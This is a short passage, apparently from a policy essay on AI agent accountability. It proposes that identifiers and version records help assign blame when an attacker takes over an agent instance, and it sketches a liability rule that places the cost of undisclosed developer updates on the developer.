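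Identifiers and version records could help investigators assign responsibility. In an example from Chan and colleagues, an attacker takes over one instance of an agent, and the record might show that neither the developer nor the operator intended what it did. If responsibility is divided, a rule could require the wholesaler to pay the shop first and let the wholesaler recover the money from the developer if an undisclosed update caused the breach. The shop would not have to work out whether the wholesaler or the developer was at fault, and the developer would have a reason to announce its updates.
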